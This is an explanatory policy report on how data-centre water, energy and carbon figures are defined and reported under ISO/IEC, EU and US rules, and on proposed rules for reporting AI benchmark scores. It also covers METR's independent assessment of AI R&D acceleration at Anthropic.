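For water usage effectiveness (WUE), the ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 9* (2022) defines a data centre's yearly consumption as the water that enters the site minus the water that leaves it. However, none of its three reporting categories uses exactly that definition. Category 1 counts all the water that enters. Category 2 subtracts water that goes to a non-industrial use elsewhere, such as a park. Category 3 also subtracts rainwater and any water that industry reuses, and adds the water used to generate the data centre's electricity.

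Suppose a data centre's computing equipment uses 100 million kWh a year. The site takes in 100 million litres of water, of which 75 million evaporate, 15 million go to a park and 10 million go to the sewer. Its PUE is 1.2, and generating its electricity consumes 3.142 litres of water per kWh, the US average.

| Rule | Million litres | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| The standard's basic definition | 100 − 25 = 75 | 0.75 |
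| Category 1 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Category 2 | 100 − 15 = 85 | 0.85 |
| Category 3 | 85 + 120 × 3.142 = 462 | 4.62 |

Category 1 is close to withdrawal, though Masanet notes that it omits water that leaks from the utility's pipes before reaching the site. Only category 3 covers the water used to generate electricity, and its result depends on a factor that the reporter has to find. The European version of the standard, CENELEC's *Information technology* (2022), gives example factors in a non-binding annex, and by Masanet's account the international version's examples date from 2002. With the newer US estimate of 4.35 litres per kWh, the category 3 figure rises from 4.62 to 6.07.

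The companion standard for PUE lets operators choose where to meter the computing equipment. A meter at the backup power system also records the energy lost between there and the servers. If those losses are 3 percent, metering there lowers the example's PUE from 1.20 to 1.17 and its category 1 WUE from 1.00 to 0.97, so the meter's location matters much less than the choice of WUE category.

WUE also leaves out the water that fills closed cooling loops when a site opens, but the amount is too small to matter. Masanet estimates 0.5 to 1.5 million litres for a 100-megawatt data centre, about what three to eight US homes use indoors in a year.

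The ISO/IEC standard for water usage effectiveness (WUE) requires at least twelve months of data and sets no limits or targets. It includes a separate peak WUE, which is more relevant to a town's water utility than the yearly average. ISO/IEC has marked the standard for revision.

### Reporting laws in Europe and the United States

In the EU, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report every year under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). Operators report to a European database each site's total energy use, computing equipment energy use, water input (including how much was drinking water), waste heat passed on for reuse, renewable energy use, server capacity and data traffic. The indicators do not separate AI from other computing, so they cannot show a model's footprint.

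Operators must measure water by category 2, or by category 1 if they can't, and state which they used. The regulation does not require them to report the water used to generate their electricity. The public tables add the operators' figures together and label the sum "total water consumption". The invented data centre would contribute 85 or 100 million litres to that total, depending on the category used, although it consumes 75 million.

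The average across sites also depends on how they are weighted. Suppose two sites each use 100 million kWh for computing. One cools by evaporation, uses 110 million kWh in total and has a WUE of 1.8 litres per kWh of computing. The other has dry coolers, which use more power but no water, so its total is 150 million kWh and its WUE is zero. Together they use 0.9 litres per kWh of computing. But the regulation weights each site by its total energy, which gives the dry site more weight, so the published average would be 0.76.

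On 21 September 2026 the European Commission adopted a label that grades data centres' energy and water efficiency from A to G, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reported that the European Parliament and Council then had two months to object. The March draft, the Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), bases the energy grade only on power usage effectiveness (PUE), with an A for 1.15 or less and a G above 1.9.

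A grade based on PUE can penalise an operator for saving energy. If computing takes 100 units and cooling and losses take 25, the PUE is 1.25, which earns a B. Better servers might cut computing to 80 units and the overhead to 22. Total energy falls by 18 percent, but the PUE rises to 1.28, which earns a C. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) makes the underlying criticism that the draft does not address the efficiency of the computing equipment. The European Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

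The United States has no comparable national reporting system. Masanet cites a count of more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data centres' water use introduced since January 2025, but many such proposals never become law. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made data centres report their water use to their water suppliers. California's emissions law, SB 253, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions starting in 2026. The law relies on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, so that body's choices now have legal effects.

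### Energy figures for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document its "known or estimated energy consumption". If the provider doesn't know the consumption, it may base the figure on the computing resources used. The Act does not specify whether the figure covers training, inference or both.

Under the code of practice, the Act's energy requirement covers both training and inference, but companies that sign the code report them differently. They record training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, they record only the computation, in FLOP, that a stated task takes on stated hardware, because the energy depends on who runs the model and where. Providers have to describe their method because the Act leaves the Commission to prescribe one later. For Olmo 3, "training energy" could mean 1.95 GWh for the final runs or 12.3 GWh for all development.

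These figures go to the AI Office and national regulators on request, not to the public. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The energy rule doesn't cover water.

Standards bodies have done less on AI than on data centres. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI's environmental sustainability in 2025, but technical reports contain no requirements. The IEEE, an engineers' association, began drafting a standard for measuring AI's environmental impacts. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has a general method for assessing the life-cycle impacts of digital equipment and services.

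The Software Carbon Intensity specification, written by the Green Software Foundation and adopted as an ISO/IEC standard in 2024, adds the emissions from running software to a share of those from making the hardware, then divides by a functional unit. Buying clean power through certificates or contracts does not lower the score. Under that rule, Google would have reported 0.09 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per median prompt instead of 0.03. The developer chooses the functional unit, so one product can have a score per prompt, per user or per token. The foundation has since written a version for AI, with separate scores for those who build a model and those who use it.

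### The dispute over purchased electricity

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol requires companies that buy clean-power contracts to report emissions by both the location-based and the market-based method. The rule covers yearly inventories but not per-prompt figures, so Google was free to publish only the lower number for Gemini.

The protocol's market-based method lets a company match its electricity use with clean power over a whole year. In October 2025 the body behind the protocol proposed that the clean power should be generated in the same hour as the use, on a grid that could deliver it to the buyer. For example, a data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 2,400 MWh a day, the same amount that a solar farm generates by producing 300 megawatts for eight hours. If the data centre buys the farm's output, annual matching covers all of its use, but hourly matching covers only the 800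 MWh it uses while the farm is producing.

| Rule | Clean power credited | Emissions per day at 345 g per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | None | 828 tonnes |
| Market-based, matched over the year | 2,400 MWh | 0 |
| Market-based, matched by the hour | 800 MWh | 552 tonnes |

Supporters of the change argue that solar power bought at noon doesn't run servers at midnight. Opponents reply that hourly matching is expensive, that many grids lack the data, and that it would discourage companies from paying for wind farms on distant, coal-heavy grids, where they would cut emissions most. The last argument is a good reason to give companies credit for such projects, but a weaker reason to subtract the emissions they avoid from the emissions of the power a company uses, because the two are different quantities.

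Companies' positions seem to follow what they have already bought. Google, which set an hourly clean-power goal in 2020, supports hourly accounting. Amazon and Meta, which have bought very large volumes of clean power on yearly matching, back a group that wants accounting by avoided emissions. As concessions, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's proposal for hourly matching would exempt smaller users and protect some existing contracts. The final standard was due in 2027. Until the rule changes, a company that buys enough solar power to match its yearly electricity use can still report zero emissions from that electricity. Closing this gap depends partly on the companies that use the protocol, because reporting is voluntary in most places.

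The European data-centre regulation has a similar gap. Its renewable share counts certificates the operator has bought and retired as equivalent to power from rooftop solar panels, so a data centre on a coal-heavy grid can report 100 percent.

### What Google could still choose

Google's published averages, including a WUE of 1.15 and a PUE of about 1.09, show how much reported figures can vary under these rules combined. The category 1 figure below adds back the fifth of its water withdrawals that Google does not consume.

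| Quantity | Figure Google published | Another recognised count |
|---|---|---|
| Water per kWh of computing | 1.15 litres, consumed on site | 1.44 litres by category 1 |
| Same, with the electricity's water | None | 4.9 litres by category 3, with the US average factor |

The category 3 figure assumes that Google uses no rainwater and that nobody reuses its wastewater. A company that wanted a small number could report on-site water use and market-based carbon emissions without breaking any of these standards. None of them defines a prompt or requires companies to report a mean instead of a median.

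### The October 2026 recommendations

Masanet's review sets out 14 practices for estimating data centres' water use. According to the review, analysts should state whether a figure covers withdrawal, input, consumption or discharge, and whether it includes water used to generate electricity, and they should define these terms and use them consistently. They should publish and justify every input, choose inputs that fit the places and years studied, explain how they account for hydropower, and give a range. The calculation should be repeatable, with separate results for each kind of water, and the total should be compared only with quantities of the same kind. The remaining practices cover peer review, limitations and future work.

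His 24-fold range for US data centres in 2030 shows why the inputs need defending. Each value comes from a published study or forecast.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for computing | 295 billion kWh | 612 billion kWh |
| WUE | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| PUE × water per kWh of electricity | 1.15 | 13.3 |
| Total consumption | 404 billion litres | 9,670 billion litres |

The electricity forecast contributes a factor of only two, while the water factors contribute a factor of nearly twelve. The water factor for hydropower is the least settled. One US source gives 84 litres per kWh if the analyst attributes all of a reservoir's evaporation to hydropower. The figure is 4.32 if the analyst subtracts the water the land lost before the dam was built and divides the rest between hydropower and the reservoir's other uses, such as irrigation.

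Masanet's review scored 31 studies from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) on each practice. Their explanations of hydropower scored lowest, at 1.2. None of the studies stated which category its WUE or PUE belonged to. Of the 18 that compared data centres with something familiar, only seven did so soundly. A common mistake is to compare a data centre's water consumption with the 138 gallons a day that an average US home takes in, most of which leaves as wastewater and isn't consumed. Newer studies were not consistently better than older ones, which suggests that good practice won't spread unless journals, funders or regulators ask for it.

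### Secrecy, cost and local meaning

Masanet wants operators to publicly report withdrawals, inputs, consumption, discharges, PUE and WUE for individual sites. The EU collects some of these data but treats all figures for individual sites as commercially confidential and publishes only national and EU totals and averages. Guidi and Dominici also withheld the names and locations of the 472 US sites they mapped because the data were commercially sensitive.

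The secrecy objection is stronger for some figures than for others. Anyone who knows a site's water input and its WUE can divide the first by the second to get the energy its computing equipment uses, which a competitor would like to know. For the invented data centre, 85 million litres divided by 0.85 gives 100 million kWh. Publishing only the water input would give a town most of the information it needs and reveal much less about the business.

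Cost is a weaker objection, at least in Europe. Category 1 requires operators to measure only the water coming in. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked for leniency on the EU's indicators, and the regulation let operators with technical difficulties omit water and several other figures from their first report. Operators now have to measure these figures anyway, so publishing them would add little expense.

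The strongest objection is that one number hides local conditions, which Peters (2026) raised on behalf of the technology trade association CCIA in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) adds that water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse affect one another, so a good score on one can lower the score on another.

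Some operators have tried to set water limits that depend on location. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's *Water Usage Proposal* (2025) multiplies a base WUE of 0.4 by factors for climate, water stress and type of water. For data centres that cool with drinking water, the limit is 0.44 in Madrid and 2.2 in Tallinn, where water is plentiful. The Madrid limit rises to 2.64 for those that use seawater or treated sewage.

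This objection applies more to company-wide averages than to disclosure. Guidi and Dominici found that cooling data centres strains river basins mostly in the western and south-central United States, while the water used to generate their electricity is concentrated in a few grid regions, often in the east. Three of the 24 grid regions in their study account for 59 percent of that water. In Virginia, the largest US data-centre market, much of the water burden comes from electricity generation, so a permit review that covers only cooling would miss it.

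## Reporting rules for AI evaluations

The standards for energy and water mostly define what a company counts. Rules for test scores have to cover more, because a developer can change the test conditions as well as how it counts the result. Evaluators can keep the questions secret, fix the settings in advance, repeat the test themselves or require developers to disclose the conditions. Each of these steps prevents some ways of getting a flattering score but not others.

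### Disclosing the test conditions

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) presents STREAM, a checklist for grading how well AI developers report their tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The criteria are meant to be rigorous but realistic for developers to meet. Readers give a developer's report 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for each it does not. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist, partly to learn which criteria are hard to meet.

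Disclosing a test's settings makes it harder to pass off an unusual test as an ordinary one. This takes the developer little work because the settings are already in its logs, though it means giving up some secrecy. But a reporting checklist doesn't improve a weak test, and a total score doesn't show which items are missing. On a checklist of 20 criteria, a report that satisfied 10 and omitted 10 would get 10 points, the same as a report that earned half a point on all 20. Readers therefore need the grade for each criterion.

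The US standards institute NIST drafted broader guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices are only beginning to emerge, and adoption is voluntary. The deadline for comments was 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points NIST to research on the reliability of AI agents, which an average score can hide.

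A companion document, AI 800-3, deals with the margin of error. NIST uses a statistical model to estimate "generalized accuracy", roughly the score a model would get on the wider population of questions from which the benchmark is a sample. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, and gets the same 160 right every time. As a statement about those 200 questions, its score of 80 percent has no margin of error. As an estimate for similar questions, it has a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way:

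1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.055

A developer that reports a narrow margin of error without saying what it measures can make a small lead look conclusive. NIST tested its method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or the interpretation of results. Scaffolds and repeated attempts matter most in agent and safeguard tests, and selective framing happens mainly in interpretation. For agent tests, the document refers evaluators to NIST's draft and a protocol from METR, among others.

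The EU's code of practice goes further for the companies that sign it, but its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, signatories must submit a report that documents their risk analysis and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. That comparison rests partly on benchmark performance, so a company's choice of test settings could help determine whether it needs an outside evaluation.

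### Private and refreshed questions

Disclosure doesn't help if the model has already seen the answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. In 2026 NIST launched AITE, a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

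The usefulness of a private test depends partly on who holds the questions. If the developer holds them, outsiders can't repeat the test or see whether it is fair. If a research group holds them but a developer paid for them, as with FrontierMath, the developer may have most of the material anyway. A government institute has less to gain from a high score, but it may be slow to build new tests. Testing a model that runs only on the developer's computers also means sending the questions there, so each use makes the set a little less private. The holder can ask the developer not to store the questions, but can't easily check whether it complies.

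Keeping a test secret also hides its faults. Outsiders found many of the broken tasks in the SWE-bench family because anyone could read them. They can't check a secret set, so its holder has to pay for audits. A compromise is to keep only some of the questions private and compare a model's scores on the two parts, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath. But the comparison is a weak check when the private part is small. If a model scored 80 percent on 400 public questions and 70 percent on 50 private ones, the gap would not be strong evidence of leaked answers, because luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

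Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from any leak but makes scores harder to compare over time. When METR revised its time-horizon tasks, it ran the old models on the new tasks and published both sets of numbers, so readers could separate changes in the test from changes in the models. Evaluators can do this only while the old models are available and someone pays for the extra runs.

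### Fixing the settings and repeating the test

Suppose a developer can choose among three token limits, two scaffolds, three rules for repeated attempts, and two versions of the task list (with and without the tasks it considers faulty). That gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible scores for one model on one benchmark. If the developer must name its settings before it sees any result, it can publish only one of the 36 as its planned score.

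An evaluation plan set in advance can be wrong. A token limit that suited last year's models may cut off this year's halfway through a problem, and a bug may appear only when the test runs. A sensible rule would let the developer depart from the plan if it also reported the score under the original plan and explained the change.

Committing to a plan in advance fails if the developer has already run the test in private. The developer can try all 36 combinations, announce the best one as its plan, and then run it again in public. So advance commitments work best when an outsider holds the questions and runs the test, or at least when the developer must log every run.

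Repeating a test independently, as Epoch AI did with o3, shows when customers can't reproduce a reported score. But outsiders can usually test only the version on sale, and they may use less computing power than its developer would. Their score is then a fair measure of the product but a weaker guide to the most the model can do.

### The profit rule and a table for test scores

Companies that report profits have long faced the same temptation. US companies must prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), but many also publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out certain costs. For example, a company that lost $20 million under GAAP could add back $45 million of share-based pay and $15 million of restructuring costs, then announce an adjusted profit of $40 million. Free Writings (2025) traces the rules on such figures to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, in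 which Congress sought to end their misleading use. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation G the next year.

Regulation G applies whenever a company that reports to the SEC, or someone acting for it, publicly discloses material information that includes a non-GAAP measure. As Deloitte's *Regulation G* reproduces the text, the company must present two things with it:

1. the most directly comparable GAAP measure, and
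2. a reconciliation, by a table or another clear method, of the differences between the two.

The reconciliation must be in numbers for past results, and also for forecasts as far as the company can provide them without unreasonable effort. The invented company could still announce its $40 million, but it would have to show the $20 million loss and the two items that account for the difference. In documents filed with the SEC, the GAAP figure must also have "equal or greater prominence", under the rule in Deloitte's *Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*.

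The SEC rule doesn't cover AI benchmarks. Winston & Strawn (2024), a law firm, explains that operating statistics such as unit sales or customer numbers fall outside the rule's definition, and a test score is even further from a measure of profit. But benchmark reports could use the same method. The table below applies it to two invented models on a 500-task test.

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
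| Standard settings: one attempt, no tools, all 500 tasks | 62.0% (310 of 500) | 66.0% (330 of 500) |
| More attempts, any success counts | +8.0 (ten attempts, 40 more tasks) | +3.0 (three attempts, 15 more tasks) |
| Web search and code tools | +7.0 (35 more tasks) | +9.0 (45 more tasks) |
| Dropped tasks | +5.6 (40 dropped, 5 of them solved) | None |
| Headline figure | 82.6% (380 of 460) | 78.0% (390 of 500) |

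Model A leads by 4.6 points in the headline figures but trails by 4 points under the standard settings. Its developer may have good reasons for every step. Some of the 40 dropped tasks may be broken, for example. With the table, a buyer can accept the use of tools, reject the ten attempts and ask for the list of dropped tasks. Casper and colleagues' itemised compute reports would let readers judge training totals item by item in the same way.

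The rule has to specify the order of the steps. If Model A solved only two of the 40 doubtful tasks under standard settings, dropping them first would raise its score from 62.0 to 67.0 percent, a gain of 5.0 points instead of 5.6. Order could matter much more for tools and repeated attempts, because a model with tools may need fewer tries. A developer who could choose the order could make the least defensible step look small.

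A reconciliation table requires extra test runs, which can be expensive for long tasks, and an agreed first row. Unlike finance, which has GAAP, AI has no body whose standard settings everyone accepts. The nearest US candidate, NIST's draft, is voluntary. The table also doesn't reveal problems that affect every row. If Model A trained on the answers, its 62.0 percent is too high as well, and if its developer tested 27 versions and reported the best, all five figures partly reflect luck.

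### What METR could check at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can look beyond published scores if a company gives it access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions, and requires, among other things, that they hold no equity in the company.

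METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tests how well this works. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI's help with the research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

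METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The assessment and the commentary on it contain several other numbers that someone could quote as the speed-up.

| What the figure measures | Multiple |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
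| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Same index, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Staff's own view of their personal productivity | About 12 |

Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the last figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji. That figure measures how fast people feel they work, and a researcher who sets up experiments twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left the qualifier "well-specified tasks" out of even the central figure, summarising the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

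Readers can't retrace how METR reached its judgement, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR could still disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. These disclosures are a safeguard because they at least show readers where the argument has gaps.

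METR's greater access in the later project came with more secrecy. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the whole review but made no redactions. Its control over the later project also went beyond the text. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

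Private access still revealed a choice of wording that no outsider could have found. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, probably too high if anything, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, since the public wording would have been equally true of 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

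An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey, which the report used as evidence that Anthropic's models could not automate research. The survey covered 20 people, so each answer accounted for five percentage points. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since.

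### Objections to fixed rules

Tests become outdated quickly. CORE-Bench measures whether a model can rerun a published paper's code and confirm its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from succeeding about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to reaching the top of the scale fifteen months later. A regulation that named CORE-Bench could have become useless before it took effect. But a rule can fix the form of the report and leave the choice of test to a body that updates it. The reconciliation table would work with any benchmark, just as Regulation G has stayed in use through more than two decades of change in what companies sell. Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) instead recognise that they will often need to adopt at least "the state of the art". That duty keeps up with new methods, but it leaves more room to argue about what it requires.

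Standard settings can also understate what a model can do. A test with one attempt and no tools may miss a dangerous ability that appears with ten attempts and a search engine, and regulators who relied on it would be wrongly reassured. This is a good reason to publish both scores, as the table does. Their order can depend on the claim being made. If the claim is that a model is useful, the standard score should be at least as prominent as the other. If the claim is that it is safe, the score under the strongest settings should come first, because missing a danger usually does more harm than a false alarm.

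Finally, developers may try to game any rule. They can train for the standard settings or stay just inside a limit, for example by testing exactly ten versions to avoid LMArena's label for developers that test more than ten. Regulation G partly addresses this problem by banning misleading measures in general, in addition to imposing specific duties. The SEC staff's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* explains that a measure can be so misleading that even detailed disclosure of every adjustment would not fix it. A company therefore can't defend a misleading profit figure just by pointing to a correct table. The ban depends on an agency that can demand records and punish offenders. The EU's AI Office can do some of this for the models it oversees, but the operator of a private leaderboard can do little more than remove the score.
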